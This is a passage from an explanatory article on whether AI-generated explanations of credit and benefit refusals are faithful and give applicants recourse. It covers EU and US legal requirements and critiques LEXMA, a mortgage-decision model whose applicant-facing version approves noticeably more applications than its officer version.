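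Ordinary quality checks miss the problem. Across the 20 models, citing a true reason predicted recourse no better than chance. When GPT-6 Luna judged whether the stated reasons were correct, its ratings ranked a working explanation above a failing one 62 percent of the time (chance is 50 percent). When it judged whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved, the figure was 97 percent. A bank that uses a model to review its refusal letters should have it make the second judgment.

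Recourse validity is a lenient standard because an explanation passes if *any* change to the cited facts would reverse the decision. The paper also tested whether advice worked as written. Three small models were required to say what the person should change, and their advice worked only 17 to 21 percent of the time, although 25 to 34 percent of their explanations were recourse-valid. In the three benefit systems, between 45 and 86 percent of the refusals with several reasons could not be reversed once facts such as citizenship were treated as fixed. The study did not measure whether models tell applicants when a refusal cannot be reversed.

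These models could read the rules they were explaining. Without the rules in the prompt, the share of Gemma-4-31B's explanations that gave recourse fell from 97 to 58 percent, and for public housing it fell from 100 to 15 percent. A fine-tuned loan model has no written rules to consult for its own decisions. If the bank's lending policy can be written as explicit rules, it is safer to compute the reasons from those rules than to ask a model to recall them.

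### What the law requires

European law already gives people like Anna Kovacs some right to an explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit as insufficient. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22, 2025). According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

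The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, according to the passage quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The word "actually" in effect requires the explanation to be faithful, so a plausible account of how lenders usually assess credit would not be enough.

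The judgment also allows a national court to accept as sufficiently clear a counterfactual explanation that tells the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is one acceptable form of explanation, but it isn't compulsory. The judgment does not require recourse, since the different data might concern something the person can't change.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organization bases a decision about a person on the output of a high-risk AI system. The person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including assessing a person's creditworthiness.

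Article 86 began to apply on 2 August 2026, with most of the Act. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules that classify and govern Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum also shows the general date unchanged and the high-risk requirements delayed. The amendment did not change Article 86. At the end of 2026, a bank could therefore argue that the right exists but that no loan model counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The amending text does not settle whether that argument is correct.

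A second provision, the amended Article 111, could matter for longer. It applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the new date only if the design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030. On a literal reading, a private bank that introduced its model in 2026 and left the design alone might not owe Anna Kovacs an Article 86 explanation even in 2028. She would still have her rights under data protection law.

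Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender in the United States that refuses credit has to send an adverse-action notice with the specific, principal reasons. The regulation's official commentary says these must describe factors the lender actually considered, and that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. So American law also requires a kind of faithfulness without requiring recourse. Arunkumar V points out that such lists assume a person can act on one reason at a time. An applicant with five independent problems could receive an accurate notice of four, fix them all and be refused again.

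### A mortgage model for officers and applicants

*LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* presents LEXMA, a system similar to the invented bank's model. LEXMA decides on mortgage applications and explains each decision to a loan officer or to the applicant. The researchers built it from Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, and US mortgage records from 2024, in which lenders had approved about 75 percent of applications. The model always writes its reasoning, then the explanation, then the decision.

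Training had three stages.

1. *Imitation.* GPT-5 wrote explanations and decisions for 30,000 applications, and the model learned to reproduce them. When GPT-5's decision differed from the lender's, the researchers asked it to find its likely mistake and try again. With only two possible decisions, that request gives away the answer, so some of these explanations are justifications of a known result.
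2. *Correct decisions.* In reinforcement learning on 15,000 applications, the model made several attempts at each one and earned 1 for matching the lender's decision and 0 otherwise. Training compared each reward with the group's average. If six of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.75, so a right attempt scores +0.25 and a wrong one −0.75. Training then makes the whole text of the right attempts more probable, including their explanations.
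3. *Tone.* On 1,000 applications, the model earned rewards for messages to applicants that were readable at an eighth-grade level and contained polite phrases. The researchers trained a separate set of added weights for this and froze the ones that had learned to decide.

The accuracy figures below come from the paper. The approval rates follow from its precision and recall, assuming that lenders also approved 75 percent of the test applications.

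| System | Accuracy | Applications approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B before training, officer prompt | 63% | 58% |
| GPT-5, officer prompt | 64% | 57% |
| LEXMA, officer version | 85% | 74% |
| LEXMA, applicant version | 83% | 87% |
| Gradient boosting (a standard method for tables of data) | 88% | 77% |
| Approving everyone | 75% | 100% |

Training clearly improved the decisions. The gain over GPT-5 is less impressive because GPT-5 did worse than a rule that approves everyone. Gradient boosting, which gives no explanations in words, was still slightly better than LEXMA.

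A more serious problem is that the applicant version approves about 13 percentage points more applications than the officer version, so the two must disagree on at least that share of them. The separate weights were meant to change only the tone, and the researchers conclude that the decisions stayed essentially the same. Accuracy barely changed, but the applicant version would approve about 59 percent of the applications that lenders had declined, compared with 29 percent for the officer version. Unless the bank settles the decision before generating the message, some applicants would receive an approval while the officer read a refusal.

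Three experienced loan professionals compared messages to applicants from the trained and untrained models and preferred the trained model's in 24 of 30 cases. In a larger study, online participants preferred the trained model's messages in 78 percent of 536 comparisons. Their rating of how concrete and doable the next steps were rose from 3.4 to 4.1 on a five-point scale.

These ratings measure plausibility, and they may partly reflect the decisions themselves, since the untrained model was wrong far more often and a bad decision is hard to explain well. The professionals' rating of how well the message fitted the decision and the file rose the most, from 2.2 to 3.9.

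The researchers argue that the explanations are faithful because they come before the decision, so rewarding correct decisions favors explanations that support those decisions. But the model still has the whole application as input when it produces the decision, so the decision could be independent of the explanation. The researchers did not cut off, corrupt or replace the explanation to see whether the decision changed, and they did not change the application to see whether the stated factors mattered.

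Their main example is an Ohio application to refinance a home, which the lender had declined. The untrained model approved it. LEXMA declined it and explained that an income of $42,000 could not support the loan. This shows only that LEXMA's decision matched the lender's, though the researchers treat the match as a sign that the reasons are the right ones. The public records leave out detailed credit histories, so the lender may have refused for a reason that was not in the data available to LEXMA.

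The same application lists the share of minority residents in the neighborhood. The researchers removed each applicant's race, ethnicity and sex from the data, but this figure could stand in for race, and a paragraph about income would not reveal its influence. A paired test like those used in discrimination audits could check for that influence.

LEXMA's advice to applicants also remains untested. A simple test would be to make the suggested change to the application, run the officer version again, and count how often it approves. Readers can't test the advice by judging whether a step sounds doable. For instance, a message might sensibly tell an applicant to build up a better repayment history, but following that advice could not change LEXMA's decision, because the model's input includes no detailed repayment history.
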